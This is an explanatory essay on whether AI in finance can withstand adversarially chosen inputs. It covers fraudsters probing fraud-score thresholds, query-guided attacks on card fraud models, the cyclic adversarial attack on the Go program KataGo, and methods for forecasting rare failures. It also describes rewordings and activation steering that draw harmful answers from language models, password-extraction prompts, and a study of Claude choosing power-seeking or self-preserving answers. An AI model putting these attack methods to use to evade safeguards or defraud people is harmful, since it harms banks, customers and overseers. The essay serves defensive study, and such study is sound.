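# Can AI in financial systems be made reliable against rare, adversarially chosen inputs?

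## What it means for a financial model to be reliable against chosen inputs

Banks, brokers and payment services use machine-learning models to approve card payments, score loan applications and place trades, and some have begun to let models move money on a customer's behalf. These models learn from past records and are usually right about new records that resemble them, but they get a few wrong. Adversarial robustness is the field that studies what happens when someone deliberately looks for those few. An adversarial input is one that a person picks because they want the model to err, and in finance that person usually profits when it does.

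### One payment

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) uses the example of an order for $500 shoes, placed in the name of Smith at 3 a.m. on a Monday, to introduce a fraud system that Amazon runs in production.

The system first turns the order into features, the numbers that a model takes as input. Some describe the order itself, such as its price and the hour it was placed. Fraud systems commonly add others that summarise history, such as the card's usual spending. Several risk modules each produce a score, and a weighted combination of these scores gives $s$, the estimated probability that the order is fraudulent. If $s$ is above a threshold, the order goes to a human investigator. Otherwise the order passes, and the goods ship and the money moves without human review.

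The threshold depends on the price. Let $v$ be the price, $m$ the profit margin, $d$ the share of the price that the seller loses when a fraud gets through, $c$ the cost of an investigation, and $f$ the cost of annoying an honest customer with one. Passing the order earns $vm(1-s) - vds$ on average. Investigating it costs $c + f(1-s)$, and in this simplified accounting earns nothing. Passing is the better choice when

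$$s < \frac{vm + c + f}{v(m+d) + f}.$$

With a 10% margin, $d = 0.9$, and, for illustration, $c = \$5$ and $f = \$20$, the Smith order passes if its estimated chance of fraud is below about 14%. A $50 order passes below 43%. The designers let some fraud through on purpose because stopping all of it would cost more than it saves. This makes financial sense, but it also creates a threshold that fraudsters can find. They "poke" at the system, as Butler and colleagues put it, and their orders come to cluster just below the threshold.

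More human checking cannot fix this. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025), a review, cites Visa in reporting that Visa's system handles more than 150 billion authorisations a year and gives each one a risk score in under a tenth of a second.

Financial firms use AI for more than detecting fraud. In the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 81% of the financial firms they surveyed were adopting AI at some level. Fraud detection had reached at least the pilot stage at 58% of firms and credit-risk modelling at 54%. The security of these models depends on which of their inputs outsiders can write. A loan applicant fills in the application form. Anyone with a brokerage account can post and cancel orders, which are part of the market data that trading models read. Anyone can publish a false news story. An LLM agent,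 meaning a large language model with access to tools such as a payment account, reads web pages and messages that strangers wrote. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress that attackers often work through legitimate channels like these, without needing to break in.

Agents with real authority over money are still uncommon, at least in Britain. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had broadly autonomous ones. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. For now, most of the exposure is in scoring models like the one that handled the shoes.

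### Average-case reliability

The usual way to say how good a model is looks like this:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ an input, $y$ the correct answer, and $D$ the mix of inputs in ordinary use. The loss $\ell$ is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, so $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the share of ordinary inputs the model gets wrong. Average-case reliability means this share is small.

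A fraud detection model can have a low error rate without catching any fraud, because fraud is rare. The public dataset of European card payments that *SecureBank* (2025) uses contains 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions. A model that approves everything is right 99.8% of the time on this data. Practitioners therefore prefer measures such as recall, the share of frauds that the model catches, together with the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate payments that it wrongly flags. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) recommends counting the fraudulent dollars that a model flags on each type of payment. These are better measures, but they are still averages over past fraud, which doesn't include payments from someone who has studied this particular model and designed them to get past it.

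### Threat models and worst-case reliability

Any claim about an attacker requires a threat model, which states what the attacker can see, change and spend, and what the attacker wants. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents a threat model for card fraud that differs a good deal from those researchers devised for image recognition.

In card fraud, a transaction's features can be split into three groups. The fraudster controls some, such as the amount, knows but cannot change others, such as the card's fixed details, and neither knows nor controls the rest, which are mostly summaries of the card's and the terminal's history. After each attempt, the fraudster learns only whether the payment went through. The fraudster cannot practice without risk, because every query is a real attempted fraud and a failed one may mean losing the use of a card. But the payment doesn't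 have to look innocent to a person, because people review only a few payments.

A feasible input, then, is an altered record that could really exist: it obeys the rules of the data (no negative amounts, for instance) and changes only what the attacker controls. Call the set of all inputs that the threat model allows $A$. Worst-case reliability concerns the maximum over that set:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{(x,y)\in A} \ell(f(x),y)$$

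Since the loss is 0 or 1, so is the maximum. Either the model is right on every allowed input or there is at least one on which it is wrong, and a single failure among trillions gives the same answer as a million failures. Almost no useful fraud model will score 0 here. Researchers more often work with a quantity in between, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, defines under the name robust risk:

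$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Reliability against chosen inputs can be measured by how often an attacker could change the model's decision by altering an ordinary record $x$ to some $x'$ in the allowed set $A(x)$ around it. Experiments usually can't find the worst allowed change for each record, so they run a particular attack and report its success rate, the share of attempts that change the model's decision. A low success rate may only reflect a poor attack, so it doesn't guarantee that a better one would fail.

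In an experiment by Lunghi and colleagues, two fraud-detection models trained on European card data missed far more of the frauds designed by an attacker than ordinary ones. The attack is a program that proposes values for the features it controls, learns whether the payment passed, and shifts its next proposals towards what worked. A neural network missed about 10% of ordinary test frauds but 86–88% of the attack's first 300. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, missed almost the same share of ordinary frauds but 46–87% of the attack's, depending on how many features the attacker controlled or knew.

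These numbers may overstate the risk. The dataset's columns are anonymous, so the researchers had to assign at random which ones the attacker controlled, and a real fraudster might control fewer, or less useful ones. On synthetic data with meaningful fields, the random forest did much better, letting through 12–33% of the first 300 chosen frauds, compared with about 18% of ordinary frauds. The neural network still let through 62–80%. The type of model evidently matters, and two models with the same test score can differ widely under attack. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports from workshops with 13 European banks that tree-based models were the main type for both credit scoring and fraud detection, with neural networks used mainly for fraud. That is mildly reassuring, though 13 banks are a small sample and the forest's results got worse as the attack went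 on.

Attack success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or objectives, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from robotics, points out. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) reports a 13.6% success rate against a fraud system in live use, compared with 86% for Lunghi and colleagues. The attackers in the 2021 study had the training data, built a copy of the model to practise on, and tried to keep their changes inconspicuous to human operators. Lunghi and colleagues' attacker had no training data, could learn from hundreds of attempts, and did not try to make its changes inconspicuous. The two figures therefore don't show that the live system was six times safer.

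### One error in a million

Suppose a payment service handles 10 million payments a day and its model wrongly passes one fraud per million payments. All the numbers in this example are invented. At $500 each, the ten daily errors cost $5,000, so the model is excellent for a service of that size.

An attacker who wants to find one of the errors would need a million attempts on average by guessing blindly, but can use the model's answers to guide the search. The attacker can start with a fraudulent payment that the model blocks and a harmless one that it passes, try something halfway between them, and keep halving the gap. Twenty halvings shrink the gap to about a millionth of its original size. Zeng and colleagues describe a method that cut the number of queries by about 75% by concentrating on a small subset of the features. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*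 (2026) assumes an attacker who may submit any valid input and observe the resulting label. In card fraud, those submissions cost money. If the search takes 2,000 attempts at $15 each, it costs $30,000.

Then the attacker reuses what worked. At 20 payments an hour, $500 each, for the 72 hours before anyone notices, the loss is

$$L = g \times r \times T = \$500 \times 20 \times 72 = \$720{,}000,$$

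where $g$ is the amount taken per use, $r$ the number of uses per hour and $T$ the time to detection. The one-in-a-million rate appears nowhere in this formula. If engineers made the model a thousand times better on ordinary inputs, the ordinary losses would fall from $5,000 a day to $5, and the attack, provided the attacker could still find a flaw, would cost $720,000 as before. A rare input that arises by accident arrives at its own low rate. Once an attacker has it, the attacker sets the rate.

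The overall accuracy would barely change either. The attack adds 480 errors a day to the usual ten, so the model is still right on 99.995% of payments while the attacker is stealing money.

The thief's profit depends on how quickly the service detects the fraud. If the thief resells the goods at half price, 72 hours of fraud brings in $360,000, or $330,000 after the cost of the search. If the service notices after 6 hours instead, it loses $60,000 and the thief collects $30,000, which only covers the cost of the search. *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) accordingly aims to detect the start of an attack. Its method adds up risk scores for several warning signs, such as very short gaps between transactions, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

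The weak assumption in the example is that the same trick keeps working. A burst of similar payments changes the history features, which may push the score over the decision line, and the bank may update its model. Butler and colleagues update theirs by giving newly confirmed frauds a weight of $\beta e^{-\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the distance from the decision line and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable constants, so the frauds closest to the line count most. None of the 13 banks in Singh and colleagues' sample lets a model keep learning by itself after deployment, because they want models to stay stable and auditable. A weakness therefore remains until somebody retrains the model or adds a rule.

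### Four things one might bound

The example contains four different quantities, and a claim that a system is "reliable" could be about any of them.

1. The error rate on ordinary inputs, one in a million here. Testers estimate it from records that the model did not train on, and statistical methods extrapolate to failures too rare to show up in the test.
2. The error on any allowed input. Researchers attack the model to look for failures and retrain it on what they find; for some models they can compute a certificate, a proof that no input within a stated set changes the decision.
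3. The attacker's profit, $330,000 here. Designers try to make the useful changes so expensive, or the return so small, that the attack loses money.
4. The total loss, $720,000 here. Operators put a hard limit around the model, a cap or halt that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs.

A bound on one of these often does little to limit the others. A model can have excellent test results and still have a flaw that anyone can exploit all weekend. A certificate covers only changes within its stated set, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can edit a field that was assumed to be fixed. Bounding the profit deters thieves, who stop when stealing doesn't pay, but it may not deter someone who is willing to lose money to hurt the bank. A hard limit works without any assumptions about the attacker. If the service in the example capped the payments that the flaw could reach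 at $50,000 a day, three days of attack would cost at most $150,000, however badly the model performed. However, the cap would also block honest customers' payments on a busy day, and an attacker could still take up to $50,000 each day.

One of the business restrictions that FraudFox accepts, "at most y lost due to fraud", is a target, though it can be mistaken for a limit of this kind on total loss. The system chooses its settings by calculating how they would have performed on past orders, so the figure holds as long as future fraud resembles past fraud, and attackers have an incentive to change their tactics.

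## The Go program KataGo: strong play with exploitable failures

The board game Go is a better place than finance to test whether the gap between average-case and worst-case reliability closes by itself as models improve. If it does, a good enough fraud model might leave an attacker no mistakes to exploit. Financial data make this hard to test because they are noisy and some frauds look just like honest purchases. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules are exact, every game has a clear result, and the best programs play far better than any person.

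*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2025) gives further reasons to expect a Go program to withstand attacks. An attacker can only play legal moves, which leaves few options on each turn. The rules of Go also don't force a trade-off like the one a bank faces, where stopping more fraud means bothering more honest customers. And because the programs learn by playing against themselves, they face an adversary from the start of training.

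KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, loses to opponents that human amateurs can beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the first of these opponents (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a post for the research non-profit FAR.AI, Gleave, McLean and colleagues warn of similar flaws in automated trading, where "bad actors are incentivized to exploit" them. They make this comparison in one sentence, and neither work tests a financial model, so it is an argument by analogy.

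### Training an opponent to find the flaws

KataGo combines a neural network with search. Given a board position, the network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search uses this output to choose which continuations to explore. More search makes the program stronger. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a 2023 version surpasses the best human players once it searches 64 positions per move.

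In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has a copy of KataGo and can run it on any board position to see the network's output, but cannot read the network's weights. KataGo stays the same throughout. The attacker's own program, the adversary, can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary starts as a random network and plays repeatedly against the frozen KataGo. It trains only on its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its first opponents are early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it wins often enough, the researchers match it against a later version or let KataGo search more.

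The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner, scattered a few stones in KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game, and the scattered stones kept KataGo's territory from counting under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took about 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The flaw was narrow enough to specify exactly, so the researchers could fix it with a rule in ordinary code that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

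They then attacked the fixed program and found a weakness that was much harder to remove. Training the second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is a day's work by one graphics processor), about 14% of KataGo's training compute. Tseng and colleagues later put the share at 10% in the longer version of their paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a strongly superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

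Game theorists call the quantity at stake here exploitability:

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\alpha} W(\alpha, \pi) - W^*$$

Here $\pi$ is the program under attack, $\alpha$ is any strategy an opponent might use, $W(\alpha,\pi)$ is the opponent's chance of winning with that strategy, and $W^*$ is the opponent's chance if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute the maximum over $\alpha$ for Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible positions. But any adversary's win rate minus $W^*$ is a lower bound on the program's exploitability, so the program is exploitable if any adversary wins more often than $W^*$.

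### The ring

The second adversary uses a method called the cyclic attack. It builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them with a connected ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, gradually fills the empty points next to it, and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and often that estimate collapses only one move before the capture. Monitoring for low confidence would therefore have given no warning of the attack.

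Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to do this without a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

The best recent result against KataGo in ordinary play came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, as 권 (2026) reported in a Korean newspaper article, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Shin had a two-stone head start, which a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values at about 17 points. The same report says that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and that Shin won the second game by keeping the position simple and protecting his lead. The comparison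 with the amateur's result is rough because the two feats involved different versions of KataGo, but the world's best player needed a head start to win by playing well, while an amateur who knew the flaw could win even after giving KataGo a head start.

Other people have used the ring to beat several other strong Go programs. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine, who understood the idea and could adapt it, beat Leela Zero too. David Wu, who developed KataGo, told Scientific American in 2024 (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

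### Three repairs

A beginner can learn to avoid the ring after a short explanation, so one would expect a superhuman program to learn it too. Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of teaching KataGo to do so. They wanted a program that avoids game-losing blunders a person wouldn't make, and that no adversary trained with little compute can reliably beat, even if the program doesn't play perfectly.

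All three repairs helped against the original adversary, and all three failed against new ones:

| Repair | What the new adversary exploited | Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions (December 2023 network) | A "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known attack positions (May 2024 network) | A larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
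| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A long ring, with many stones one move from capture | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network architecture | A ring with small groups inside, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even with KataGo searching only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. Using a slightly changed version of the cyclic attack, it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

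KataGo's developers continued this training, and Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks that had received more than twice as much of it. One of the new adversaries exploited a flaw that didn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that was effectively dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though the network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids. More search weakens the attack because the consequences appear within a few moves. The developers added examples of this "gift" attack to the training too, but the May 2024 network then lost to an attack that used a bigger ring.

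To test whether the developers had used too few attacks, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, for nine rounds. Each version of KataGo learned to win over 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained on. But the final adversary still won 59% of games against the final KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 42% when it searched 65,536.

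A real attacker wouldn't have taken part in the nine rounds, so the researchers also trained an adversary from an early starting point that had seen none of them. It learned its own variant of the ring, which did well against modest search but won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions per move, so the repair gave some protection. The training also weakened KataGo in ordinary play, where the original beat the hardened version in 66% of games at that setting, though the rules of Go may not require a trade-off between strength and robustness.

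KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might miss a ring of stones that stretches across it. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games when the program searched 65,536.

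This result is weaker evidence than the others about how much compute an attack needs. The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, much less than the adversary's total, so the last row of the table shows 467%. But the result does rule out convolution as the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, though nobody has yet confirmed this. A program that only plays itself may rarely build large rings, and neither side has learned to attack them, so it gets little practice at judging them.

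Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a better result by combining the two designs in one network. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the combined network cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. This is an improvement against a known attack, but KataGo had done even better against the same adversary before Wang and colleagues retrained that adversary. The important test is whether the combined network can withstand a new adversary trained against it.

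What KataGo learns from one ring doesn't carry over to the next. Rings differ in size, in what sits inside them and in how much room each side has left, and these differences combine into an enormous number of cases. A person learns the general idea and applies it to all of them, but KataGo seems to learn only the cases it has practised and some similar ones, so the next adversary has many others to exploit. Defences for language models face the same problem because, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on them, the attacker "always moves last and adapts to whatever was deployed".

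### How far the comparison with finance holds

The Go attacker has some advantages over a card fraudster. Practice games require only computing time, nobody bans the adversary for losing, and KataGo doesn't change during the attack. The Go adversaries needed far more than 100,000 practice games. At the $15 per attempt assumed in the earlier payment example, even 100,000 attempts would cost a card fraudster $1.5 million, about four times what the thief in that example collected.

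The bank can also notice an attacker searching for a flaw, since a sudden run of similar declined payments is evidence that someone is probing. KataGo plays each game against the adversary without using information from earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep track of past games and update the program while the attacker is still searching. Fraud systems already do part of this by using features based on past activity, though banks that retrain their models only occasionally lose some of the benefit.

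However, the fraudster may not have to practise on the bank. Pelrine learned the ring from records of games against an open program, then beat programs run by other people. A fraudster who can build or buy a model similar enough to the bank's could make most of the trial attempts in private and use real cards only at the end. How well this works depends on how similar the two models are, and the adversary's 3.5–6.1% win rates against unfamiliar programs suggest that it can work badly.

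In other ways, defending against adversarial inputs is easier in Go than in banking. KataGo can generate as many practice games as its developers can pay for, and the result of each is certain. A bank has a limited number of confirmed frauds, some of them wrongly labelled, and its customers keep changing how they shop. KataGo can also search ahead because the rules fix what each move does, whereas a fraud model has a fraction of a second to decide and no exact rules for what a customer will do next. A fraud model that is too cautious also declines honest customers' payments, while an unnecessarily cautious move by KataGo affects only the game.

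The attack's 97% win rate against KataGo therefore should not be used to estimate a fraud model's failure rate. The Go results do bear on how to judge evidence of reliability in finance. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents did not predict how it would play in its worst games, and its perfect record against a known attack did not predict how it would do against the next one. Noisy data and changing customers give no reason to expect either kind of evidence to be more trustworthy in finance.

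The difference in costs does change what counts as a successful repair. Tseng and colleagues count a repair as a failure if an adversary that attackers could afford to train still wins reliably. A bank could accept a repair that makes an attack cost thieves more than it earns them. By that standard, the nine rounds helped somewhat, because the final adversary had used 7,337 GPU-days in all, over three times as many as the original, and won less often. But the separately trained adversary needed only 1,401 GPU-days to win 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, so a bank that used the 7,337 GPU-day figure to estimate the cost of an attack would have overestimated its safety.

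## Forecasting rare failures from test results

One response to results like KataGo's is to test more. A bank can replay millions of past payments through a model and, if none causes a failure, calculate how common failures might still be. A real fraud model misses some frauds in any large test, so the bank would apply the same calculation to a rarer failure, such as wrongly approving a payment above $100,000.

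### What a clean record proves

Suppose the model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and testers draw $n$ inputs independently from ordinary traffic. The chance that they see no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system handles n randomly drawn test inputs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. If failures were more common than that, more than 95% of tests of this size would have produced at least one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

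A million clean tests therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of three per million payments, which would mean 30 failures a day for the payment service in the earlier example, with its ten million daily payments. The model in that example, which failed once per million payments, would have a 37% chance of completing the whole test without a failure. Showing that the service averages less than one failure a day takes 30 million clean tests, or three days' traffic. The same ratio holds for any period, so to rule out an average of one failure a year, the bank needs three years' traffic, about 11 billion payments, without a failure. Customers and fraudsters would have to behave the same way throughout, and somebody would have to establish the right answer for every payment.

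Aviation engineers met this problem at much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program allowed a failure probability of only $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

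Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed bugs along the way. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

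The exception is a system that makes few decisions and runs much faster in testing than in use. Bank models partly qualify, because a bank can replay old payments on many computers at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also check whether each answer was correct. A bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it weeks later.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route, and named banking among the critical uses of software. They asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability of another $t$ clean hours is

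$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t},$$

which is one half when $t = t_0$. A month without failures gives even odds of another month. Anyone who wants to be confident of a million hours after testing for a thousand must, in effect, have believed it before the test began. Repairs weaken the evidence further, because a repair can introduce a new fault. A bank that retrains its model every month never has more than a month of live experience with the current version.

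### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail test doesn't record how close the model came to failing. Language models, for example, choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

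*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step method for using these small probabilities to forecast failures that no test has yet produced.

1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest. Plot each one against the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of queries that score higher, and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line there.
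3. Extend the line to the point where $S = 1/n$, for a deployment of $n$ queries. The score there, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, is the forecast for the riskiest of the $n$ queries, and $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$ turns it back into a probability.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a 1-in-10,000 chance ($10^{-4}$) of eliciting the behaviour, and the tenth riskiest has a 1-in-a-million chance ($10^{-6}$). The 1,000 tests could easily produce no failures. A straight line through the two scores implies that the exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have an exponent of about −2.7, or a 1-in-460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have about a 1-in-60 chance.

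Jones and colleagues tried this on four of Anthropic's Claude models, with queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

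Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key term, and their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to pick power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, given different instructions about its job. Those forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 on the questions where the test set had produced no such answers.

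A bank could try the same method on a fraud model, using the risk score to measure how close the model came to a wrong decision. The bank would have to extrapolate a little further than Jones and colleagues, who went up to about three orders of magnitude. Going from a million tests to a year of payments at ten million a day is about three and a half.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that the forecast can fail badly on real queries. They took prompts that people had sent to chatbots and a public dataset had labeled toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

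A forecast can fail because one kind of input is too rare to appear in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum show this with a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. The most dangerous prompts, which a computer had optimised to extract the password, made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Without them, the ten highest test scores came from milder prompts, and the line fitted to those scores gave little information about the dangerous ones. Even when the test includes every kind of input, the tail can curve away from the line beyond the highest test score.

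Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. An early version without safeguards also improved the forecast, but it raised the highest leak probability on new prompts from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore uses only training signals that would lower a risk score. A bank that adopted it would still need to check the losses separately, because predictable failures can still be expensive.

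### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Extrapolation avoids producing severe failures during testing. The alternative is to make failures common on purpose and then correct for having done so, a technique known as importance sampling:

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the ordinary distribution, $Q$ is one that produces more failures, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failing case that is 1,000 times as common under $Q$ as under $P$ counts as a thousandth of a failure.

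In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating the probability that a random input makes a language model output a particular token (a word or piece of a word). They used very small models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They ran more than four billion random inputs to measure the actual probabilities, then gave each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, with a search for inputs that favoured the chosen token, did best.

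However, importance sampling works only if its search finds an input that triggers the output. If a bank's testers can't find the flaw, their estimate is zero, but a thief with a better search may still find the flaw. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find such an input. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent, so $n$ real runs yield $n^2$ artificial ones. This method did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

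Later work has improved both approaches. Angell and colleagues altered a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled from the altered model, and corrected the result for the change. This required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model and focuses sampling on partial answers that look likely to end in a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of $10^{-8}$ can be split into eight steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening if the previous step has happened.

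*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows how to calculate the average output of a simple kind of neural network from its weights, without using any samples. This is more efficient than sampling, but the method only covers networks with random weights, before any training, so a bank can't yet use it on a fraud model.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

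All these estimates concern inputs from a stated distribution, and an attacker can change the distribution. Let $D$ be the traffic that the bank tested on and $D'$ the traffic during an attack. If the attacker can make any given input at most $\kappa$ times as common as before, then

$$\Pr_{D'}[\text{failure}] \le \kappa \Pr_{D}[\text{failure}].$$

In the earlier example, the thief sent 480 payments a day through the flaw. If ordinary customers together make one such payment a day, $\kappa$ is about 480, and the limit rises from 30 failures a day to 14,400. If they never make one, $\kappa$ is infinite and the clean test gives no limit.

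KataGo played 50 games against the original cyclic adversary without losing. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on that adversary's win rate. This bound did not apply to a retrained version of the adversary, which won 47% of its games.

Small changes in wording can make a rare failure much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguard. One rewording raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Someone could have found that wording just by rephrasing the request.

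Schwarzer and Niekum found that the squared forecast error in the password game rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the later prompts from the others. Their retraining still worked, but it needed samples of the later prompts, which a bank wouldn't have before an attack. They also prove that two streams of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases when the number of inputs is large enough, so a bank can't rule out an attack just because its traffic looks normal overall.

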